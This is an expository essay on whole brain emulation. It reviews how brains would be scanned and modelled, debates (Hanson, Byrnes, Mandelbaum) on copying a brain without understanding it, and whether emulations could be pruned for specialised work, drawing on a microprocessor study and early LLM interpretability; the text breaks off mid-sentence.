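# Reverse engineering the brain as a route to general intelligence, and pruning brain emulations for specialised work

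## What an emulation is, and what reverse engineering or pruning one would mean

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves much as the original did. Nobody has managed this even for a worm. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay on what emulating a human brain would take, Schons nonetheless thinks the first human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades.

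If it does, one question is whether scientists could use the copy to reverse engineer general intelligence, which means working out what each part of the brain does and why, well enough to rebuild the function in another form. Another is whether engineers could prune the copy, which means removing parts of it while keeping its performance on a chosen task, until it could do only that task, such as bookkeeping.

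### Neurons, wiring and learning

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals through branched projections called dendrites and sends signals out along another projection called the axon. The signals it sends are mostly brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Schons puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, count at least 10^14 synapses. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which neuroscientists often study because it is so small, has about 300 neurons.

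A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses that connect them. It lacks much of the information needed to predict how the brain will act. For example, it may show that neuron A contacts neuron B at twelve places without showing how strongly A affects B, or whether A excites or inhibits it.

The wiring also changes. Experience alters synapses and neurons through processes called plasticity, which are the basis of learning. Some of these changes fade quickly. Others strengthen or weaken a synapse according to its history of spikes, and over longer periods the brain grows new connections and loses old ones. If a modeller leaves all of this out, the resulting frozen emulation could react to events but not learn from them.

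### The three steps of an emulation project

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model that draws on both.

Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. Electrodes can time individual spikes to the millisecond, but they reach only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Researchers can also make neurons glow when active and film them through a microscope, which covers far more cells but is usually too slow to separate one spike from the next. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best recordings in *C. elegans* reach roughly half.

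Mapping is done after death and destroys the tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, in most projects with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The images show where the synapses are but little of their chemistry, which largely determines how they behave. Complete maps at this resolution exist only for small animals such as the worm and the fruit fly.

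In the modelling step, each neuron becomes a set of equations. A simple version, the integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up its inputs and produces a spike when the total crosses a threshold. A more detailed version, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, tracks the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Both contain adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the cell recovers after a spike. Schons estimates that even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of them. Modellers adjust these numbers until the digital neurons behave like the recorded ones. They then check the model against recordings they held back, or connect it to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

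Schons considers the shortage of data for setting these numbers the main obstacle, well ahead of computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues add that observing a brain is often not enough to determine them, because several different settings can fit the same recordings. They propose perturbing the brain as well, for example by switching chosen neurons on or off and measuring what changes elsewhere.

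### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the inner workings of another machine so that it can run that machine's software. The economist Robin Hanson drew on this meaning in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, where he told the science journalist Horgan that brain emulation aims to port the software in one human brain to new hardware.

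Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A simulation also matches the outputs but does not necessarily reproduce their internal causes.

Sandberg and Bostrom give a more formal version. Let a system have an internal state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule $f$ as inputs $I$ arrive, and let a second rule $g$ turn the state into outputs:

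$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model has its own state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$. It simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if, in addition, $F = f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition rules out a model that works quite differently inside and gives the right outputs only because someone chose a clever $G$.

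This definition, taken strictly, is too demanding for brains. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs have nothing in common, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation of a person would then do something the person might well have done, though not necessarily what they would have done.

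What counts as an emulation also depends on the level of detail chosen. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. Most participants at their 2007 workshop expected a human emulation to need something between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. This assumes that the brain has a level below which the details stop mattering to what happens above. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

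Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and it is not clear that a much fuller record would help. Sandberg and Bostrom consider recording everything a person sees, hears and does, and estimate the total for a lifetime at less than 2 × 10^14 bits. That is about two bits per synapse, which would have to encode both the synapse's strength and which neurons it joins.

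Usage is not settled, even among close colleagues. Schons, who co-wrote the diary example, argues in his own essay that language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. He compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles. On both accounts, a system can match behaviour without containing the mechanism that produces it in the brain, and reverse engineering such a system may reveal nothing about that mechanism.

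### Where the idea comes from

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts gradually taking over the brain's functions. They credit the computer scientist Ralph Merkle with the first careful technical analysis, in 1989, and the roboticist Hans Moravec with popularising a technical scenario in his book *Mind Children*. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen to wages and population if people learned to copy minds before they learned to build human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom's own roadmap, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed the proposal's requirements and testable assumptions, and deliberately left out social and ethical consequences. Hanson (2016) took up the social consequences in a book, *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy where emulated people, or "ems", do nearly all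 the work. In 2023 the organisers of the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) knew of no comprehensive technical evaluation since the roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues set out to provide one two years later.

### What "general intelligence" means

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a person can. This definition concerns what a system can do and leaves open whether the system is conscious.

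Sandberg and Bostrom never define the term, but two of their criteria for a successful emulation come close to defining it. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species, so a human one would have general intelligence more or less by definition. A "social role-fit" emulation can fill a particular role, for example by doing everything required in a job that humans normally do. For a demanding job the two criteria might amount to the same thing, but for a routine one they might differ greatly. The prospect of a pruned worker depends on that difference, because an emulation that had lost most of its range, and perhaps all of its ability to learn, might still do the job.

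### Tweaking, ablating, extracting and distilling

An engineer with an emulation of a professional translator could do several quite different things to change it, study it or get cheaper translations from it.

A tweak changes an emulation's settings without removing any parts, so the emulation still needs as much computing power to run. For example, an engineer might imitate the effect of a stimulant by altering how every synapse responds to one chemical. Hanson expects the useful changes to emulations to be only "a limited set of tweaks", because complex brains will remain poorly understood.

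Ablation is an experiment that silences or deletes part of a system to learn what the system can no longer do. Neuroscientists already do something similar in living animals with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. This would be easier in an emulation, because an engineer could set a group of neurons to zero, see whether an emulated translator loses its grammar or its vocabulary, and then reload a saved copy.

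Extraction takes one part out and uses it alone as a tool. An engineer might, for example, try to keep whatever handles language and discard the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom use "partial brain emulations" for models of a subsystem or a small volume of brain, and they expect these to be useful in themselves. But an extracted part loses the signals it used to receive from the rest of the brain, so somebody has to supply a substitute. How hard that is depends on how cleanly the brain divides into modules. A correspondent on a mailing list claimed that the brain is modular enough to make such surgery easy. Hanson replied in *Critical take on The Age of Em* that the evidence offered did not show the brain to be any more modular than most software.

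Distillation trains a second, smaller network to imitate the outputs or internal activity of a larger one, and leaves the larger one intact. The engineer would have the emulation translate many documents, then train the small network on the results. If the training uses outputs alone, the product is a simulation of the translator, like the model trained on the diary. It has a large advantage over that model, though, because a diary is finite and an emulation can keep answering new questions for as long as someone pays for the computing. Training on internal activity as well brings the copy closer to the original's workings, but does not guarantee that it works the same way.

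Pruning uses the same operation as ablation, deleting parts, for a different purpose. The engineer deletes parts and keeps the deletion if the translations stay good. Extraction can be seen as its extreme case, with one region kept and everything else gone. A pruned emulation is an emulation from which parts have been removed so that it does one kind of work, and it soon stops being an emulation of the whole brain in any strict sense, since Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the original's neurons. (Neuroscientists also use "pruning" for the brain's own loss of connections, which is a form of plasticity and a separate matter.)

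### Why cutting is harder than copying

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between knowing how a piece of brain is organised and responds to signals, and knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs the first kind of knowledge. Given a complete list of the parts and the local rules for how they affect one another, a computer can calculate what happens next even if nobody understands how the activity produces thought. They accept that some functional understanding is necessary in practice, at least to decide which data to collect and to test the result. But on their view, a human emulation could still run and do a job while its makers had little idea how it did so.

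Not knowing what each part of a brain does matters much more for pruning an emulation than for making one, because a copy keeps every part. Pruning requires choosing which parts to remove, and there seem to be only two ways to choose: understand what the parts contribute, or delete some and see what happens.

The second way is unusually easy in software, because the engineer can copy the emulation, delete a part, run some tests, and go back to the saved copy if the tests go badly. But the number of possible deletions grows very fast. The 300 neurons of a worm allow 300 single deletions, 44,850 deletions of a pair, and about 10^90 combinations altogether. For a human brain, the pairs alone come to nearly 4 × 10^21. Nobody could try them all, so the engineer would have to go step by step or delete neurons in large groups. A step-by-step search can easily mislead, because if two regions can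 each stand in for the other, deleting either one alone seems harmless even though the emulation needs one of them. The tests also detect only the losses they are designed to measure, so an emulation pruned for translation may pass every test on commercial contracts after losing the ability to notice a joke.

Even if the search succeeded, the engineer would know that the remaining parts were enough to pass the tests but could still have no idea how they produced a translation. Pruning by trial and error is therefore possible in principle without reverse engineering. Reverse engineering would make pruning far easier, but it might also make it pointless, since somebody who understood how the translator worked could build a translating machine directly, without emulating a brain.

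## The arguments on whether a brain can be copied without being understood

Like Sandberg and Bostrom, Hanson thinks engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, provided they had good models of its cells. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, doubts that such a copy would ever work, and expects researchers to need a fairly complete account of the brain's functions first. Others would train an artificial network to imitate recordings of behaviour and brain activity instead of modelling cells. If Byrnes is right, nobody will have a working human emulation without also having much of the knowledge needed to prune it.

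### Porting the brain like old software

Hanson explains in *The Age of Em* that to port software, a programmer only has to make the new machine follow the old one's machine language. In *Singularity Rising*, the economist Miller (2012) gives the example of a programmer who writes an emulator for Atari games without having to know why a particular game contains blue dots.

In a brain, the nearest thing to a machine language is the behaviour of the cells. Hanson therefore asks for cheap parallel computers, a scan fine enough to show which types of cell connect where, and a model of how each type takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. His case that these would be enough comes from a passage of *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes at length, and from an earlier blog post, Hanson's *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011). Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

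1. The brain's main function is to turn input signals into output signals and changes of state, and evolution has shaped it to do this robustly and efficiently.
2. A system shaped for that purpose keeps the physical variables that carry its signals largely isolated from the far more numerous variables that do not.
3. Each type of brain cell therefore has a description as a signal processor that is much simpler than its full physics, and scientists can eventually find it.
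4. The signal processing of a whole brain is the sum of the signal processing of its cells.
5. So anyone with the cell models and a good enough scan can emulate the brain.

The case for copying a brain without understanding it depends mostly on the claim that brains isolate their signals from other physical variables, which Hanson developed in reply to the writer Timothy B. Lee. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee argued that emulating a computer works only because its designers wrote down which details of the machine matter. Nobody wrote such a specification for the brain, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out, and Lee expected the resulting errors to grow as they do in a long-range weather forecast. Hanson answered that a signal processor, unlike the weather, has a function, and would fail at it if stray physical variables kept disturbing its signals. He noted that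 200,000 people at the time used artificial ears, which do not model the ear's full physics, and that people can do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug.

These examples are weaker evidence than they look. The engineers who built artificial ears knew what an ear is for, so the devices are at least as much a success for reverse engineering as for blind copying. An artificial ear also feeds a living brain, which learns to interpret its crude signals, whereas a whole-brain emulation would have no second brain to compensate for its errors. Drugs disturb a working brain that has ways of stabilising itself, which is different from building a brain out of billions of slightly inaccurate parts.

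Hanson has also changed his view of how much inaccuracy an employer could accept. In 2011 he thought that the equivalent of brains on mild drugs would be "plenty sufficient" to replace most workers. After his book appeared, he wrote in *Chace on Age of Em* that people on recreational drugs are much less valuable in most jobs, and that emulations would have to be better than that to be very useful.

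Evolution does not always isolate signals. The engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design circuits on a reconfigurable chip, and one of the resulting circuits depended on electrical side effects that a human designer would have ignored. Brains have to keep working while they grow, age and lose cells, so they have presumably faced much more pressure towards robustness than Thompson's circuits did. Hanson's premise therefore seems plausible as a tendency. But even if brains isolate their signals, researchers still have to find out which variables carry them.

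The software analogy is imperfect too. An excerpt from the book *The Brain, in Theory*, published by The Transmitter, argues that brains are not programmable, since a cat cannot program itself to play chess and plasticity changes synapses only in particular ways. Whatever a person has learned is part of the cells and synapses that do the processing, whereas a computer keeps its program separate from its processor. This does not refute Hanson, who proposes to copy the cells themselves, but it means an error in the cell models could also corrupt what the person has learned.

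Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, complained that Hanson had changed his claim. Finding the brain's key signals and how they affect one another sounded to Lee like understanding the brain in some detail. Hanson replied that he needed only decent models of each cell type. The dispute is partly about what "understanding" means and partly about time. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects scientists to have detailed knowledge of how brain cells handle signals "within a millennium at the most". Byrnes could accept that and still think scientists will understand the brain's larger parts sooner.

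### Byrnes's examples

Byrnes agrees with Hanson that the first step is to map a human connectome with as much additional data as possible. To copy the brain without understanding it, researchers would then measure neurons and lab-grown tissue until they could predict what every type of neuron does. Byrnes would instead have them work out how the brain's parts function, then go back and measure anything important the scan had missed.

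He expects an emulation made without understanding to be a huge list of numbered neurons, each with a profile of properties and a set of connections. The program he prefers would look like complicated machine-learning code, with readable names such as "value function" and "prediction error vector", plus enormous unreadable tables of numbers recording what one person had learned.

One of his examples concerns oxytocin, a hormone that makes milk flow during breastfeeding. While a mother suckles her young, oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, fire together in bursts every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone into the blood. This can be described in a sentence, but the neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others took decades to explain it from the properties of the cells, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them. A perfect wiring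 diagram of these neurons would therefore not have shown what synchronises them. Leng's 2008 computer model reproduced the bursts by having the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals into the surrounding tissue from their dendrites, which textbooks treat as a neuron's inputs.

Hanson could fairly reply that scientists did solve the problem, and that a good model of an oxytocin neuron would now include release from the dendrites. But Leng's group knew what they were trying to reproduce, so they could reject a model that failed to produce bursts. Byrnes worries that a team copying a region whose function nobody knows would have no such check, and might not notice that something was missing.

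Another example is taste aversion. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food. According to Byrnes, the aversion does not form if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. He cites work by Adaikkan and Rosenblum, who found two molecular processes in the insular cortex, a region involved in taste, that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds could measure these cells carefully and still be unable to make sense of the data.

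An emulation used for accounting could manage without taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that ordinary thought also depends on slow processes of this kind. His reason is that an idea seems easier to recall three hours after using it than a day after. He remembers reading about a possible molecular mechanism but could not find the paper, so this remains a guess.

Byrnes's example of an odd component is the synaptic triad, found in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. In a triad, three neurons meet instead of the usual two, and one of them sends its output from a dendrite. A modeller who had prepared a standard synapse and a standard neuron would have to treat the triad as a special case. He suspects the brain contains many more such cases.

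### Counting cell types against functional parts

Byrnes turns this suspicion into a rough comparison of two numbers. $N$ is the number of different low-level components, such as types of neuron, that somebody would have to characterise to copy a brain without understanding it. $M$ is the number of functional parts that somebody would have to work out to reverse engineer it. Copying looks attractive if $N \ll M$, as it would be if evolution had built many different circuits from a few standard components. Byrnes thinks $N \approx M$ may be closer to the truth, because the components are so varied.

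He also argues that $M$ is no more than hundreds or low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. These have to specify the brain's design and build the rest of the body.

The gene argument limits $N$ as well as $M$, since genes also specify the types of cell. Neither limit is strict, because different combinations of the same genes can produce many more types than there are genes. The comparison also ignores how hard each item is to study, so the two methods could differ greatly in difficulty even if $N$ and $M$ were equal. Measuring how a type of neuron responds may be routine laboratory work, while working out the purpose of a circuit may take someone a career. The reverse can also be true, as with oxytocin.

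### What an understood brain would allow

The count of functional parts covers only what the genome specifies, not what a person learns, such as French grammar or double-entry bookkeeping. Byrnes relies on this distinction when he claims that building a brain-like general intelligence is far easier than understanding a brain. Engineers would need the brain's learning algorithms, meaning the rules by which it turns experience into knowledge and skill, and whatever innate drives direct the learning. They could then train a new system from scratch without deciphering what any adult brain has learned, just as engineers can train a language model without knowing what most of its internal numbers mean.

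On this view, reverse engineering general intelligence requires much less than reverse engineering a person, but the resulting knowledge would also help less with pruning than one might hope. Someone who knew exactly how the cortex learns might still be unable to find the synapses that hold a translator's French, because those differ between translators. For narrow work such as translation, training a new system might well be simpler.

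But knowing the algorithms would let people make large changes. They could train a version of the emulation with ten times as many neurons in the cortex, or replace its innate drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price. For safety reasons, Byrnes would prefer a hypothetical emulation that nobody understands, which would run perfectly but break under most changes. Developers could put many fast copies of a kind and clever person to work, but could do little else with them. Byrnes expects knowledge of the algorithms to spread. He thinks emulations would exist for at most a couple of years before other brain-like general AI did, barring odd events such as a coup by the emulations.

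In a reply to a reader, he also considered smaller changes to reduce the computing needed, such as dropping the sense of smell or adjusting motivations. He thought it plausible that, once engineers had rewritten the learning algorithms efficiently, these changes together would reduce it by less than a factor of ten, though he offered this as an opinion rather than a calculation.

The hypothetical emulation that breaks when altered fits badly with Hanson's case for copying, which assumes that brains are robust enough to tolerate small errors in the cell models. A brain that robust might also survive some deliberate deletions, and an engineer with saved copies could look for those by trial and error. Another reader of Byrnes's post asked what would happen if a company tried to improve an emulation without understanding it. Nobody knows yet, but there seems little reason to expect every change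 to break it.

### Training a copy on recordings

Another commenter on Byrnes's post, who had belonged to a "Lo-Fi Uploading" group at a workshop on brain emulation, accepted that modelling the brain from its cells upwards is far too complex. The commenter instead proposed training a network to reproduce a brain's inputs and outputs, which is distillation with a living animal in place of the larger network. If the network learns to reproduce enough of these inputs and outputs, it may recover some of the brain's computation.

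The commenter proposed starting with mice. Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, attach more sensors to the mice, and build a detailed virtual copy of the laboratory containing a virtual mouse body. They would train one network to control that body as the real mouse controls its own, then train another to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. Later copies could then draw on both scans and behavioural recordings. The plan does not strictly require neuroscience, although the commenter thought that knowledge of the brain would help in choosing a good network design.

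Some proposals are less ambitious than full emulation. The writer Gwern, in *WBE and DRL*, discusses using brain scans, electrical recordings and eye movements as extra training data for artificial networks, and considers full emulation in some ways the least efficient route to general AI. Mitelut, in *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, suggests that researchers may be able to build models from detailed behavioural and neural recordings sooner than they can record every neuron in an animal.

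Lee argued against Hanson that biologists knew a great deal about proteins and still could not compute how they fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the folded shapes of many proteins accurately, which is somewhat encouraging for Hanson's position. But AlphaFold did this by learning from a large collection of known structures, without simulating the folding itself, and nobody has a comparable collection of minds.

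A lo-fi upload has the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary, because the recordings cover only the situations that happened to arise. In *Thoughts on Uploading*, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience expects it to be fairly easy to copy a person's behaviour to about 80 per cent, and much harder to go further, because that requires the person's memories of particular events. Predicting a network's settings from a scan is also difficult, because many different settings can produce the same behaviour. A scan would not determine one correct answer unless the researchers had somehow forced all their networks into a common layout.

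These arguments matter little to someone who wants only a system for one narrow job, such as translation. They could record a translator at work without first making a whole emulation and pruning it.

### Mandelbaum's doubts

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Mandelbaum (2022) challenges the idea that a connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, would be enough to reproduce a mind. He points to neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. They can switch a whole circuit on or off, and in *C. elegans* they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome.

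Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation face a dilemma. They can say that the mind depends on what its parts do, but that these parts are smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller. Emulation would then need far more data, and would be hopeless if it required copying every molecule. Alternatively, they can accept what he calls the biological theory of consciousness, according to which conscious experience depends on the brain's particular biological machinery. In that case, no ordinary computer would be conscious, however accurately it reproduced the brain's signals.

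He claims only that the biological theory remains a serious candidate. One argument for it, from the philosopher Ned Block, uses an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. If the experimenter then indicates any one row, they can report three or four of its letters. If asked for as many letters as possible from the whole display, they still report only three or four. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve, so being conscious of something cannot simply mean being able to report it. Other philosophers dispute this interpretation.

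Consciousness might also affect an emulation's usefulness. Mandelbaum suggests that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no motives. It would then do nothing on its own, and its makers would have a giant calculator that they could neither understand nor control.

Supporters of emulation can reply to his point about wiring that few of them propose to copy the wiring alone. Hanson asks for chemical detail in the scan. Schons says any viable emulation must include hormones, some non-neuronal cells and plasticity, among other things, but admits that no existing model has them all. Many levels of detail also lie between a wiring diagram and a copy of every molecule. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that modellers can simplify a neuron made of thousands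 of small compartments by using fewer of them, and that the errors rise gradually as the number falls. Modelling a neuromodulator might require only its concentration in each region and a rule for its effect on each type of cell.

But those rules may be very hard to find. Byrnes points out that many of the receptors involved set off chains of reactions inside the cell, which can have almost any effect over almost any length of time. Mandelbaum is therefore right that emulation becomes less appealing with each layer of chemistry modellers have to add, even if their models never approach the detail of individual molecules.

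His worry about motivation is easier to answer. He grants, for the sake of argument, that mental events are physical events. If so, dopamine helps get a person to work in the morning by physical means, and an emulation that accurately reproduces the relevant causes will start work too, whether or not it feels anything. An emulation that sat idle because its makers had left out dopamine would be inaccurate, and they would soon notice. Consciousness may matter enormously to what people owe an emulation, or to whether it is the same person as the original, but an unconscious emulation could still be useful to an employer.

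### What would settle the disagreements

The disagreement between Hanson and Byrnes is mostly empirical. A good test would be to build models of each cell type from isolated tissue, fix their settings, connect them according to a scan, and see whether they predict the behaviour of a circuit that the modellers have never observed. Repeated success would favour Hanson, while repeated failure until somebody worked out what the circuit was for would favour Byrnes. A small animal is the obvious subject for such a test. The McGovern Institute quotes Davy Deng, one of its doctoral students, as calling a small worm's nervous system the most promising path to whole brain emulation.

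Researchers can also measure the size of $N$. If they kept sampling new brain regions and soon stopped needing new cell models, the components would be as standard as Hanson's plan requires. How much chemistry a scan can capture is partly an engineering question. A contributor to *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one plan for emulating a human brain, proposes tagging a large number of receptors with combinations of fluorescent markers. The contributor thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that researchers cannot tag enough kinds of protein this way.

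Tests of lo-fi uploading should use situations absent from the training data. Researchers could give the real mouse a new maze, a drug or a minor injury, and check whether the virtual mouse changes in the same way. For a person, they could ask about events that are not in the recordings.

Linssen and Koene recommend testing any emulation on a wide range of skills as well as on its neural activity, partly because small omissions may add up. Studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of genetic variants to intelligence scores, each with a tiny effect. An emulation that left out a hundred minor processes might pass a test of each omission on its own and still be noticeably less intelligent than the original.

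Behavioural tests cannot settle the dispute about consciousness in the same way. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores quotes Sandberg and Bostrom as saying that enough "apparent success" with emulation would be persuasive evidence that minds can run on different materials. But someone who holds the biological theory could watch an emulation pass every test and claim to be conscious, and still reply that an unconscious copy would make the same claim.

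## Attempts to understand systems whose every part is visible

If Hanson is right that an emulation could run before anybody understood it, its makers could study it with a degree of access no neuroscientist has ever had to a brain. They could read every variable, silence any part and rerun any moment repeatedly. Engineers already have this kind of access to computer chips and artificial neural networks, and researchers have tried to work out how both function by examining their internal workings.

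### The microprocessor study

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare the methods' results with the textbook account. In that account, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An instruction might tell it to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores on the chip. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors, or tiny switches.

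The study used a simulation that an earlier project, Visual6502, had built. That project's team dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring, partly with software and partly by hand, much as neuroscientists map a connectome. The simulation tracks the voltage on every wire and runs the original games, which is a small success for copying from a scan. The copying was easier because every transistor follows the same simple rule. The photographs did not show 1,018 of the transistors. The team inferred these from the layout of the 3,510 they could see, so the copy presumably also relied on some knowledge of chip design.

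Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so they recorded ten seconds of each game starting up. They counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on.

Many of the results resembled findings about brains. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one. Some transistors switched on at rates that tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as cells in the visual cortex respond to particular sights. Jonas and Kording knew, however, that these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms that resembled brain waves but were only a by-product of the computing.

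Other methods revealed some facts about the chip but did not explain how it adds two numbers. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, detected some real influences between parts of the chip and missed others. Compressing the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six underlying signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

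Jonas and Kording also disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. They found 1,565 transistors whose loss made no difference and 1,560 whose loss stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Calling one of the 186 a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" could be misleading, because a game is a list of instructions held in memory, and all three games draw on the same stock of operations. Suppose that only *Donkey Kong* needs a certain kind of addition while it starts up. Breaking a transistor in the adding circuit might then stop that game but not the other two, even though the transistor's function isn't specific to *Donkey Kong*. A fourth game that needed the same addition would fail as well. *The Giant Hippocampus*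 (2026), a later discussion of the study, describes these transistors as running generic register or decoding operations that one program uses and another does not.

Removing all 1,565 apparently useless transistors to cut the chip down to a single game would be just as risky. The test disabled one transistor at a time and showed only that the chip could still draw the game's first frame. A later stage of the game might need some of them, and deleting many at once might cause a failure that no single deletion did.

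### Replies to the study

Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this proved. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas recalled that some people who heard him present the work said they had had the same idea ten years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a small team designed the chip to exact specifications, whereas the brain evolved over millions of years. The brain also has many circuits that can stand in for one another, and it changes whenever it learns. He said that in the brain "the software is the hardware", while a chip can run any number of programs.

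This last difference matters most for pruning. No transistor could have been specific to *Donkey Kong*, because the game was never in the transistors. But a skill such as speaking French is in a person's synapses, and some of those synapses might serve little else. Researchers could therefore learn more from silencing parts of a brain than from silencing parts of a chip. Brain injuries provide some evidence for this. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) cites statistical models that use only the location of the damage to predict over 60 per cent of the variance in the severity of chronic aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a stroke. However, even good predictions of which injuries will harm language fall far short of explaining how the tissue produces a sentence.

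Sejnowski's other points make brains harder to study in this way. Backup circuits can hide a part's importance, and silencing can also make a part look more important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a region of the zebra finch's brain involved in song. When researchers silenced it briefly, the singing broke down at once, but when they destroyed it, the birds recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits. An engineer who tested each deletion in an emulation for only a few seconds could likewise keep a region that the emulation could have learned to do without, though a frozen emulation might never recover.

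Jonas and Kording agree that one should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains, but reply that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse. It has few modules and one kind of part, it behaves the same way every time, and they could manipulate it however they liked. They also admit that starting up a game uses many operations at once, and that disabling transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single sum. They suggest that simpler, custom-written programs might one day separate the chip's operations in this way, but neuroscientists cannot yet do the equivalent with an animal. The study is therefore a harsher test of present-day neuroscience than of what researchers might do with an emulation, whose inputs they could control completely.

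Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, accepted the main point but told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure with a chip is weak evidence about what a whole field could do over decades with specialised tools and theories. He compared neuroscience to astronomy before Newton, when people had plenty of data on the planets but didn't know why they moved as they did.

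### Artificial networks as a second test

Artificial neural networks avoid several of Sejnowski's objections because they learn. Nobody designs the inner workings of a large language model, and what it has learned is stored in the same connections that do its processing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us".

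Researchers have better access to these networks than they would have to an emulation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can measure and repeat a model's training as well as its operation. An emulation would come without a record of the person's upbringing. But brains also differ from these networks. Nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", the historian of science Matthew Cobb said in Quanta Magazine (2025).

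Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, have developed a method called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token using a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons then processes the information at each position.

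Labelling the neurons one by one does not get far, because a typical neuron takes part in many unrelated functions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the neuron blocks using a much larger set of units called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Training minimises

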